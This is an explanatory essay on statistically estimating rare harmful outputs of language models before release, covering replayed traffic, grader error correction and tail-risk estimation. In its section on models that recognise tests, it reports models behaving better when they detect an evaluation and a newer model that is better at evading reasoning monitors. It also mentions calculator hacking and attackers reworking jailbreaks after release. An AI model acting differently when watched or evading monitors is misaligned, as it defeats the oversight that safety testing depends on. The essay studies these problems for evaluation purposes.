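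Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the graders worked without it, the average WildChat error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this could be due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models especially well, since all its conversations took place on ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that it would work as well for another lab's models, or for agents.

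### Simulating the tools that agents use

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model is working as an agent. One coding task can involve hundreds of actions that read or change files, and the files have usually changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools. They replayed about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, using GPT-5.5 to carry out the tasks and GPT-5.4 to generate the result of each action. They gave GPT-5.4 the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. For example, if GPT-5.5 issued a command that the original model had also issued, GPT-5.4 could return the recorded result.

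To measure realism, they showed another GPT-5.4-based model one real continuation and one simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but the same model family judged the realism and simulated the tools, and the team had tuned the simulator's instructions against the judge over eight rounds. In a stricter check, they replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones.

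OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, includes forecasts based on internal Codex traffic. According to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, that simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks, and Astra produced roughly half as many high-severity warnings as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The lowest rate a replay can measure

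OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Most samples in the study contain 200,000 messages. A sample of that size would include one instance, on average, of a behaviour that occurs at that rate, and would have a 37% chance of including none. A model that answers ten million queries a day would produce 50 harmful responses daily at the same rate.

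A type of misbehaviour has to be more common to be discovered than to be measured once it is known. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. A behaviour that occurs in about 1 in 35,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found no new type, so they concluded that none was that common. This conclusion depends on the audit detecting every new type that appears at least ten times. The only evidence that it would is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, which was relatively common.

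For rarer harms, a lab could deliberately test more of the risky queries and correct for this afterwards.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a lamp, a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and then even perfectly chosen queries will underestimate its rate of harmful responses. Suppose a version always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise gives a harmful response to 1 query in 10,000. Its chance of passing the zero-failure test of 29,956 queries is 5% if it recognises none of them as test queries, and 97% if it recognises 99% of them.

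Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 recognises different tests. They gave it records of its own past work, without saying where the records came from, and asked whether each was real use or an evaluation. They also used monitoring models to search its written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", their term for any thoughts about how its work would be overseen or graded.

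| Sign of test recognition in GPT-5.2 | Traditional alignment tests | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as an evaluation when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Stated that it was in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoned about oversight | 62–76% | 0.12% |

Replayed conversations gave rates within a factor of 2.6 of live traffic on all three measures. OpenAI reported a figure of 5.1% on the first measure. Traditional tests of ability, such as coding and mathematics problems, were as easy to identify as the alignment tests. The model often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the live conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

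For a release test, matching the rates at which a model treats queries as possible tests in replay and in real use matters more than keeping those rates low. If the rates match, and the model behaves equally well in both settings when it treats a query as a possible test, its harm rate is the same in both. The result would also be valid for a model that treated every query as a possible test, for as long as it kept doing so after release.

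All these measurements come from GPT-5.2, and newer models show more evaluation awareness. The independent evaluator Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1% of samples when testing GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. Transformer, another news site, reports that Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. According to the card's highlights, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

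The second finding makes the first harder to interpret. Two of the three measures in the table depend on the model writing down what it suspects, so a model that writes down less could score lower while recognising just as many tests. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. The highlights don't establish this, and it may be less true of replayed conversations than of artificial tests. But a replay can also contain clues, such as an out-of-date news story or earlier responses in another model's style. A lab should repeat the comparison between replayed and live conversations for each new model, because GPT-5.2's failure to tell them apart is weak evidence that a more capable successor would also fail.

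### Users who adapt to the new version

Replayed conversations also can't reflect changes in use that the new model itself causes. If the model is better at long tasks, people will give it longer ones. Williams and colleagues list other reasons queries may change, including new applications, connections to outside software and world events.

Their results give some evidence of how much this matters. They measured GPT-5.4's live rates from 7 to 21 days after its release, so the remaining error of at most about 2.5 includes the effect of any adaptation by then. But GPT-5.4 did much the same things as GPT-5.2, and three weeks leaves little time for adaptation. The team warns against treating the result as evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what models can do.

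People who want harmful responses have the strongest reason to adapt to a new version. Old logs contain attacks that users developed against the old version. The new version may resist these because its developers trained it on similar examples. After release, attackers can see what it refuses, change their wording and share whatever works. In the earlier example, attackers sent one query in a thousand and succeeded 5% of the time, and the overall harm rate was 6 in 100,000. If they learn to succeed 20% of the time, the overall rate rises to 21 in 100,000. If they also send one query in 200, it reaches about 101 in 100,000, or 17 times the original rate.

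A lab can prepare for some changes in use by recording a separate harm rate for each group of queries. If attackers' share of queries grows, the lab can recalculate the overall rate without a new test. If their attacks improve, it needs a new test, because the harm rate for attackers' queries will have changed.

Live traffic will eventually reveal such a change. A lab could grade 62,960 randomly chosen responses every day and raise an alarm if more than two were harmful. As long as the harm rate stayed at 1 in 100,000, the lab would have a false alarm about once every 38 days. If the rate rose to 1 in 10,000, the lab would have a 95% chance of noticing on the first full day. But at ten million queries a day, users would have received about a thousand harmful responses by the end of that day.

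## Judging which responses count as harmful

A faulty gauge gives a factory inspector wrong counts even if the sample is perfectly random. In a release test, the grader takes the place of the gauge. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* describes the two mistakes a human inspector can make, classifying a good item as defective and passing a defective one. It proposes using what is known about these errors to compensate for them.

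A grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. A perfect grader has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%.

### The rate a grader reports

A share p of a version's responses is harmful, and the grader flags a fraction TPR of them. The remaining share, 1 − p, is harmless, and the grader flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives the rate it reports:

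reported rate = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · p

If a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones, a version with a true harm rate of 25% has a reported rate of 30%, and one with a true harm rate of 2% has a reported rate of 11.6%. False alarms make up a larger share of the reported rate when harm is rarer.

If the lab knows both error rates, it can solve the equation for p:

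p = (reported rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI graders. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it becomes unstable when the two rates are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. It also requires estimates of both rates from human-labelled responses, and those estimates have errors too.

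### A test that allows for the grader's errors

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turned this correction into a pass-or-fail test. In the notation used for sampling plans, it works as follows:

1. People label a small random sample of the version's responses, finding h₁ harmful and h₀ harmless. The grader labels the same responses, and the comparison gives estimates of TPR and FPR.
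2. The lab calculates the rate that the grader would report for a version exactly at the rejectable rate, r₁ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · p1.
3. The grader alone labels a much larger sample of n responses.
4. The lab lowers r₁ by a safety margin to get the limit: r₁ − z · √[r₁(1 − r₁)/n + p1² · TPR(1 − TPR)/h₁ + (1 − p1)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/h₀]. For a buyer's risk of 5%, z is 1.645.
5. The version passes if the share of flagged responses in the large sample is below the limit.

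The three terms under the root account for chance variation in the large sample, in the estimate of TPR and in the estimate of FPR. Having few human labels widens the margin and makes the test harder to pass.

Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of passing a version at or above p1 is at most β plus a remainder that shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes. The test therefore controls this probability only approximately, and they acknowledge that it may do so less precisely when failures are rare.

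Their main illustration uses a limit of 25% failures, 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels. Suppose the grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and people find 20 of the 100 responses harmful. The formula then gives these results:

| Evidence | Harm rate at which a version passes half the time |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels only | 17.9% |
| 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels | 18.7% |
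| 10,000 grader labels, exact error rates known | 24.1% |

An ideal test would pass every version below 25%. The 10,000 grader labels bring the test only slightly closer to this ideal, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the grader. Feng and colleagues call the difference between the last two rows the "oracle gap".

The same pattern appeared in experiments on two collections of offensive comments and on safety labels for responses by Alpaca-7B, an early open model. The test kept false passes to about 5%. It failed fewer good models than a test using human labels alone, but only when the grader was accurate. A rival method, prediction-powered inference, usually did better. It takes the average of the human labels and uses the grader's labels to reduce the random error. No practical method did as well as a test in which the grader's error rates were known.

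Small calibration samples can mislead badly. In one example, 25 labelled tweets gave an estimated false positive rate of 53% for a grader, and the test passed a classifier with an error rate of 41% against a limit of 30%. Another 25 tweets gave an estimated false positive rate of zero for the same grader. These cases are not typical, because Feng and colleagues chose them to show how methods can disagree.

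One way to narrow the gap is to assume that the error rates lie within a stated range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also takes this approach. Feng and colleagues found that the assumption helped most with fewer than 50 human labels. But if the true rates lie outside the range, the test may pass too many bad versions.

### When harm is rare

A limit of 25% is 2,500 times the 1 in 10,000 used to size the zero-failure plan. Suppose p1 is 1 in 10,000 and the grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1 in 1,000. Among 100,000 responses from a version with a harm rate of p1, 10 are harmful, and the grader flags 9 of them. It also flags about 100 harmless responses, ten times the number of harmful ones.

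A version that never gave a harmful response would still get 100 flags, compared with 109 for the version at p1, so the test has to detect a difference of 9 flags. If the false positive rate were 1.1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, that alone would add 10 flags.

The formula shows how precisely the lab would have to know the FPR. Assume unlimited grader labels and an exactly known TPR, so that only the last term under the root matters. The limit is above the flag rate of a perfectly harmless version only if

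1.645 · √[FPR(1 − FPR)/h₀] < (TPR − FPR) · p1

This requires about 330,000 harmless responses labelled by people, while the direct zero-failure test needs 29,956 human labels in total. At a minute per label, that is roughly 5,600 hours, compared with 500 for the direct test. Even with 330,000 labels, a perfectly harmless version would pass only about half the time. To give it a 95% chance of passing, the lab would need about 1.3 million. Prediction-powered inference would save only about 7% of the human labels in a direct test, because this grader's labels are only weakly correlated with the true ones.

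The problem remains even with a better grader. With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, the formula requires only about 3,300 harmless labels. But 3,300 labels without a false alarm can't show that the FPR is that low, because by the rule of three it could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 1,100. Showing that the FPR is below p1 takes about 30,000 labels, as many as the direct test.

Published calibrations are usually far smaller than this. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from different peer reviews were similar. Against 164 human labels, it had a TPR of 87% (61 of 70) and an FPR of 3% (3 of 94). Three errors in 94 are consistent with an FPR from about 0.7% to 9%. A calibration of this size may be good enough for measuring something common, but it is useless for measuring a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

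A lab could calibrate a grader once and reuse it for several releases if, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes, the grader's error rates stay the same from model to model. Over ten releases, 330,000 labels would average 33,000 per release, still more than the direct test needs. The assumption is also fragile, because if a new version wrote slightly more borderline text, the grader's FPR could rise enough to make that version look like one at p1.

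### Having people check every flag

The lab can avoid estimating the FPR by having people review each response that the grader flags. If the reviewers are always right, this removes all the false alarms, and the only remaining error is the harmful responses that the grader missed. The test then finds harm at a rate of TPR · p instead of p, and the zero-failure formula becomes

n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − TPR · p1)

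| Grader's TPR | Buyer's risk with 29,956 queries | Queries needed for a buyer's risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 29,956 |
| 90% | 6.7% | 33,285 |
| 70% | 12.3% | 42,795 |
| 50% | 22.4% | 59,914 |

With a TPR of 90%, the test needs 11% more queries, and people must read only about 35 flagged responses. The plan that allows two failures grows from 62,960 queries to about 69,960, with about 70 false alarms to review. The producer's risk doesn't change if the grader catches harm equally well in good and bad versions.

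Human review also changes which kind of grader is best. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that estimates how often Pinterest's users see prohibited content. They normally publish the grader's rate without correction, so they tune its instructions mainly to reduce false positives. A lab that reviews every flag can instead accept more false positives in order to miss fewer harmful responses. If such a grader had a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%, the test would need 30,259 queries and about 300 reviews, or five hours' work.

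The lab still needs a set of responses known to be harmful to measure the grader's TPR. If the grader flags 90 out of 100, the lab can be 95% confident that the TPR is at least 83.6%, and a release test planned around that figure takes about 35,800 queries. Finding 100 suitable examples is harder, because random traffic contains too few and examples from difficult prompts may be more blatant than the harm that occurs in ordinary use. A grader that consistently missed some kind of harm, such as instructions in coded language, could be acceptable in OpenAI's deployment simulations because they compared two rates from the same grader. A release test compares a rate with a fixed limit, so the same misses would make the model look safer than it is.

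Reviewers make mistakes too. In one policy area, Dobi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's false positive rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's. The reviewer must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the acceptable items. The test set may have contained more borderline items than ordinary traffic does, but the responses sent to a reviewer would too. Dobi and colleagues report that false positives are rarely innocuous and usually fall just short of breaking the policy.

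Even if reviewers wrongly upheld only 3% of false alarms, a harmless version with 33 false alarms would fail the zero-failure plan about 63% of the time. The majority verdict of three reviewers was more accurate than a single reviewer in both policy areas that Dobi and colleagues studied, with a false-positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower in one and 1.3 points lower in the other. A lab could also have senior experts decide every upheld flag, since there would be only a few. But those experts would know that a single "harmful" verdict could block the release. Mixing in other models' responses, including some known to be harmful, would make it harder for the experts to favour the candidate and would show how often they wrongly clear a response.

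Experts may also disagree about what counts as harmful. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that some fixed procedure settles disputes. The lab should choose that procedure before a release test, because a stricter or looser reading of the definition changes p itself.

### Separate limits for grave and minor harms

Even if every label is correct, a single harm rate gives a rude reply the same weight as instructions for a weapon. Suppose one version of a model produces 90 rude replies and 1 set of weapon instructions per million responses, and the next version produces 40 rude replies and 10 sets of weapon instructions. The overall harm rate falls from 91 to 50 per million, but the more serious harm becomes ten times as common.

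Factory standards prevent this by setting separate limits for critical, major and minor defects. The Department of Defense defined a major defect as one that is not critical but is likely to cause failure or make the product materially less usable. A minor defect has little effect on use. An item with defects of several classes belongs to the most serious class, so a conversation containing both an insult and weapon instructions would count as critical. The electronics company BenQ used this system for one of its products, with acceptable quality levels of 0.65% for major defects and 2.5% for minor ones. A single critical defect led it to reject the lot and stop further shipments.

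The limits below, for a lab that sorts harms into the same three classes, are only illustrative. Each plan has a buyer's risk of 5% and assumes a grader with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1 in 1,000, with people checking every flag:

| Class | Rejectable harm rate | Harmful responses allowed | Queries | False alarms to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 7,000 | 7 |
| Major | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 69,960 | 70 |
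| Critical | 1 in 1 million | 0 | 3.3 million | 3,300 |

One sample can serve all three classes. The first 7,000 queries test the minor limit, and the first 69,960 test the major limit. The reviewers should assign the class, because a critical response that the grader mislabelled as major could be counted as one of the two major responses allowed. The lab also needs a separate TPR for each class, since a grader that detects 90% of all harmful responses may detect far fewer of the critical ones.

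A version has to pass in every class, so one that is bad in any class still has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a good version has several chances to fail. If its rate of harmful responses in each class is a tenth of the rejectable rate, it fails the test about 30% of the time, mostly because the plan for critical harms allows no failures. With 20 classes that each allowed two failures, it would fail about 41% of the time, so a lab should keep the number of classes small or allow more failures in each.

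A lab that finds two major failures in a passing test should still try to fix them. The Department of Defense applied a similar rule to contractors, stating that an acceptable quality level gave them no right to supply any defective item.

BenQ's rule allows no critical defects in the sample, but a lot that contains some can still pass, and the chance of this depends on the sample size. In a sample of 125 items, a lot with 1% critical defects has a 28% chance of showing none. If a lab tested 69,960 queries and failed any version that gave a critical response, a version with a critical harm rate of 1 in 1 million would still pass about 93% of the time. At ten million queries a day, that version would give ten critical responses daily on average.

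## Harms too rare to appear in the sample

Ruling out the gravest harms by counting harmful responses takes millions of queries, and OpenAI does not expect its replayed conversations to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Several recent methods try to estimate lower rates by measuring how close each query comes to producing a harmful response, even when it produces none.

### Versions with the same harm rate

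The versions with fixed and scattered faults in an earlier example had the same harm rate but different elicitation probabilities, e(x), the chances that particular queries draw a harmful response when someone sends them again. Repeated attempts can separate such versions. Suppose three versions each respond harmfully to 0.1% of a set of dangerous questions asked once. In version A, every question has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000. In version B, 1% of the questions have one of 1 in 10 and the rest have zero. In version C, 0.1% of the questions succeed every time and the rest never do. The table gives the share of questions that draw at least one harmful response when someone keeps asking:

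| Attempts per question | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

A test that uses each question only once can't distinguish these versions, however many questions it contains. The lab can distinguish them with little extra testing by resending a query that has already drawn a harmful response. If the lab sent that query 100 more times, the chance of at least one more harmful response would be about 10% for version A, and version B would almost always give at least one. Version C would give a harmful response all 100 times.

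Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful questions to five small open models, without any tricks to get around refusals. They compared each model's single most likely response with 10,000 randomly sampled ones:

| Model | Questions with a harmful response, one attempt | Questions with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
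|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase may come from the grader. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless response in 10,000, a model that never responded harmfully would appear to fail on 63% of the questions after 10,000 attempts at each. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests had a success rate of 100% when measured by a crude check for refusal phrases, but 50% when measured by a better grader.

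How fast the risk grows with repeated attempts depends on how the elicitation probabilities vary between questions. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one attack method succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but more often by the fifteenth. They fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the chances of success on different questions. Under this distribution, the share of questions on which every attempt fails falls as a power of the number of attempts. With an exponent of 0.4, for example, if 100 attempts all fail on 60% of questions, 1,000 attempts will all fail on about 24%. Using 100 attempts per question, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method.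 The fitted curve applies only to the questions, attack, model and grader that produced it.

### Extending the tail

In most deployments, people send many different queries instead of repeating one, and the riskiest are too rare to appear in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how risky those queries will be:

1. Draw n test queries from the same stream as the m queries to come, and measure the elicitation probability of each.
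2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln e(x)), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in m exceeds, and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values. For a wide class of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three general shapes. One of them, the Gumbel, has a tail that is approximately straight on these axes. A model's scores may not have this shape, and Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with how a model's prediction errors shrink during training.

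On such a line, the logarithm of the elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line continues that pattern:

| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
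| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 15 |

The average harm rate over the whole stream is then about 1 in 750,000. A zero-failure test would need about 2.2 million queries to rule out that rate. But more than 90% of the harm comes from the riskiest thousandth of queries, and a test of 1,000 queries contains only about one of those. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the line continuing into a range that the test barely samples.

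Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each, all designed to obtain instructions. They measured the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Estimating a probability of 1 in a million by sampling would take millions of responses per query, so they usually calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This takes only a single pass through the model, but the resulting probability excludes every other way of conveying the same information.

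They made most of their forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 queries, for deployments of 10,000 or more, and compared the method with a log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the m queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
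| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response among the m | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for a release decision. However, 72% of forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten across all settings, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The straight-line forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

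None of these deployments was more than 1,000 times larger than the test. A lab that tested a million queries and expected ten million a day in deployment would exceed that ratio after about 100 days. A bigger test may not make the line much steadier, because the line still uses only ten scores. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that methods of this kind generally rely on a small effective sample of the available observations.

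Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can fail even then. They took real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

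One cause of such errors is a rare kind of query that the test misses. If a kind makes up a share s of the stream, the chance that it is absent from a test of n queries but present in a deployment of m queries is (1 − s)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − s)ᵐ]. For a kind that makes up 1 query in 100,000, with a test of 1,000 queries and a deployment of a million, that chance is 99%. If the common queries carry little information about the rare kind, no forecasting method that uses only them can predict the rare kind's risk.

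Comparing test queries with real ones doesn't solve this problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two streams of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of average difference while the risk of their riskiest queries differs by any amount. Adding two extremely risky queries per million hardly changes the averages, but a deployment of a million queries would then have an 86% chance of including at least one.

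They propose training the model until the forecast is accurate. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks, and by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer. The training also creates a new version of the model, so a lab would have to train before the release test.

### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

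Instead of extrapolating from responses that were nearly harmful, a lab can make harmful responses common and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Angell and colleagues use it to estimate the elicitation probability of a single query:

1. Make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often.
2. Sample k responses to the query from the altered copy, and have a grader label them.
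3. Give each harmful response a weight equal to its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered copy. Give each harmless response a weight of zero.
4. Average the k weights.

Suppose the real model responds harmfully to a query 1 time in 10,000 and the altered copy does so half the time. A sample of 500 responses from the real model would contain no harmful responses 95% of the time, while 500 from the altered copy would contain about 250. If each of those 250 is 5,000 times as likely under the altered copy as under the real model, each gets a weight of 0.0002. The weighted average over the sample is then 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000, which is the real model's rate.

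The estimate is right on average, provided that the altered copy can produce every harmful response the real model can. But the weights vary, and the estimate is poor if the copy rarely produces some kind of harm that the real model does. Most samples then miss that kind of harm and give too low an estimate, while an occasional sample includes it with a very large weight. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by searching for an altered copy that stays close to the real model.

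The team's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The team checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which are unreliable at low rates. If a query's elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples contain no harmful response, and the team left queries with no harmful responses out of the comparison. Some of the estimates are below 1 in a billion, and these have no direct check.

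A footnote in the paper also gives an expected number as a probability. For a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a 1 in a million chance of a harmful response, it puts the probability of at least one harmful response a day at approximately 1. The expected number is 1, but the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. About 37% of days would have no harmful response and 26% would have two or more. The expected number and the probability are close only when the expected number is far below 1. With 10,000 queries a day, for example, both are about 0.01.

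An accurate estimate for one query can be far off for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about 1 in 1.1 million in the original wording to 19% in the most harmful rewrite. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. These are the worst rewrites, so they exaggerate the typical effect, but users will also try many wordings. Importance sampling reduces the number of responses needed for each query, but the lab still has to test enough different queries.

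A lab can apply the same correction to queries by testing more of the risky ones than a random sample would contain. In the earlier example, attackers sent one query in a thousand and succeeded 5% of the time. A random test of 30,000 queries would include about 30 of theirs. If the lab instead tested 1,000 of the attackers' queries separately and found 50 harmful responses, it could put their success rate between about 3.7% and 6.5%. It could then multiply that rate by the attackers' share of traffic to estimate that they add between 3.7 and 6.5 harmful responses per 100,000 queries overall. The lab has to know that share, and the extra queries don't measure how often the model responds harmfully to other users.

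At very low rates, the search for risky inputs can fail. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating the probabilities of rare outputs from very small models, where the true values were known and lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the output, so its estimate was zero. The rule of three can't be used to set an upper limit from that zero, because the inputs were not a random sample. Another method, which recombined the models' internal activations, tended to overestimate the probabilities. They conclude that the choice of method should depend on which error is worse. In a release test, underestimates increase the buyer's risk and overestimates increase the producer's.

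Importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors rarely have. Angell and colleagues tested only single responses from models that do not reason before answering. An agent's long tasks would be harder to reweight. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test.

### Repeated tests and accelerated life tests

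*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses a simpler method that sends the same prompts many times and counts the failures, without needing access to the weights. Broadwater tested four models on 90 safety prompts, with up to 100 responses to each. In a conventional test with three responses per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.989, but in the repeated test their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%.

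The number of repeats can't explain this contrast by itself, because repeating a prompt makes its average failure rate more precise but does not raise it. If the responses in the repeated test had received marks under the conventional test's stated scale, Gemma would have scored about 0.88, so the two tests must also have differed in some other way. The comparison between the models depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

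| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful responses and missing refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| All of these and incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Repeats still help identify which prompts fail occasionally and which fail every time. In a shorter paper on the same method, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater found that a small group of prompts caused most of the failures in the three-response test.

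Broadwater compares the method to stress testing in reliability engineering. Engineers can't wait ten years to learn whether a chip lasts that long, so they run it hot and use the result to estimate its failure rate at normal temperatures. For many chip faults, the Arrhenius equation relates the speed of ageing to temperature. If the energy needed to start the fault is 0.7 electronvolts, a typical value, a chip ages about 78 times faster at 125°C than at 55°C, so 1,000 hours in an oven are equivalent to nearly nine years of use. This works only if heat speeds up the same fault that occurs in normal use. The calculated failure rate will be too high if the oven melts a joint that would never soften in service, and a test in a dry oven will miss failures caused by damp.

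Broadwater found that raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.8, which makes a model's choice of words more random, had little effect on the failure rates of three of the models and lowered GPT-OSS 20B's from about 8% to 3%. A higher temperature would speed up testing only if it made failures more frequent, and even then a lab would have no equation like Arrhenius's for converting the result to a failure rate in normal use.

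| Method | Link to the normal failure rate | When the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Heating a chip | A physical law, with a measured energy | Heat causes a different fault, or misses the usual one |
| Importance sampling | The ratio of each response's two probabilities | The altered copy rarely gives some harmful responses |
| Tail extrapolation | A straight line through the ten highest scores | The line bends, or the test lacks a rare kind of query |
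| Repeating prompts at normal settings | None needed for those prompts | Users send other prompts |
| Raising the sampling temperature | None known | From the start |

Importance sampling has the firmest link because the lab can calculate the probability ratio for each response instead of assuming a law. Tail extrapolation puts no extra stress on the model and extends the results to a larger number of queries, as an engineer might use a few decades of river levels to estimate the highest flood in a thousand years.

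### Harms beyond the reach of these methods

All of these estimates start from a written definition of harm. Before GPT-5.1's release, nobody had a category for calculator hacking, so no method could have estimated how often it would happen. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) replaces sampling with a search through a model's possible responses, starting with the most likely. The search gives guaranteed upper and lower limits on the chance that the model's response to a given prompt breaks a rule. But a fixed automatic check decides what counts as breaking the rule, so the guarantee doesn't cover harms the check misses.

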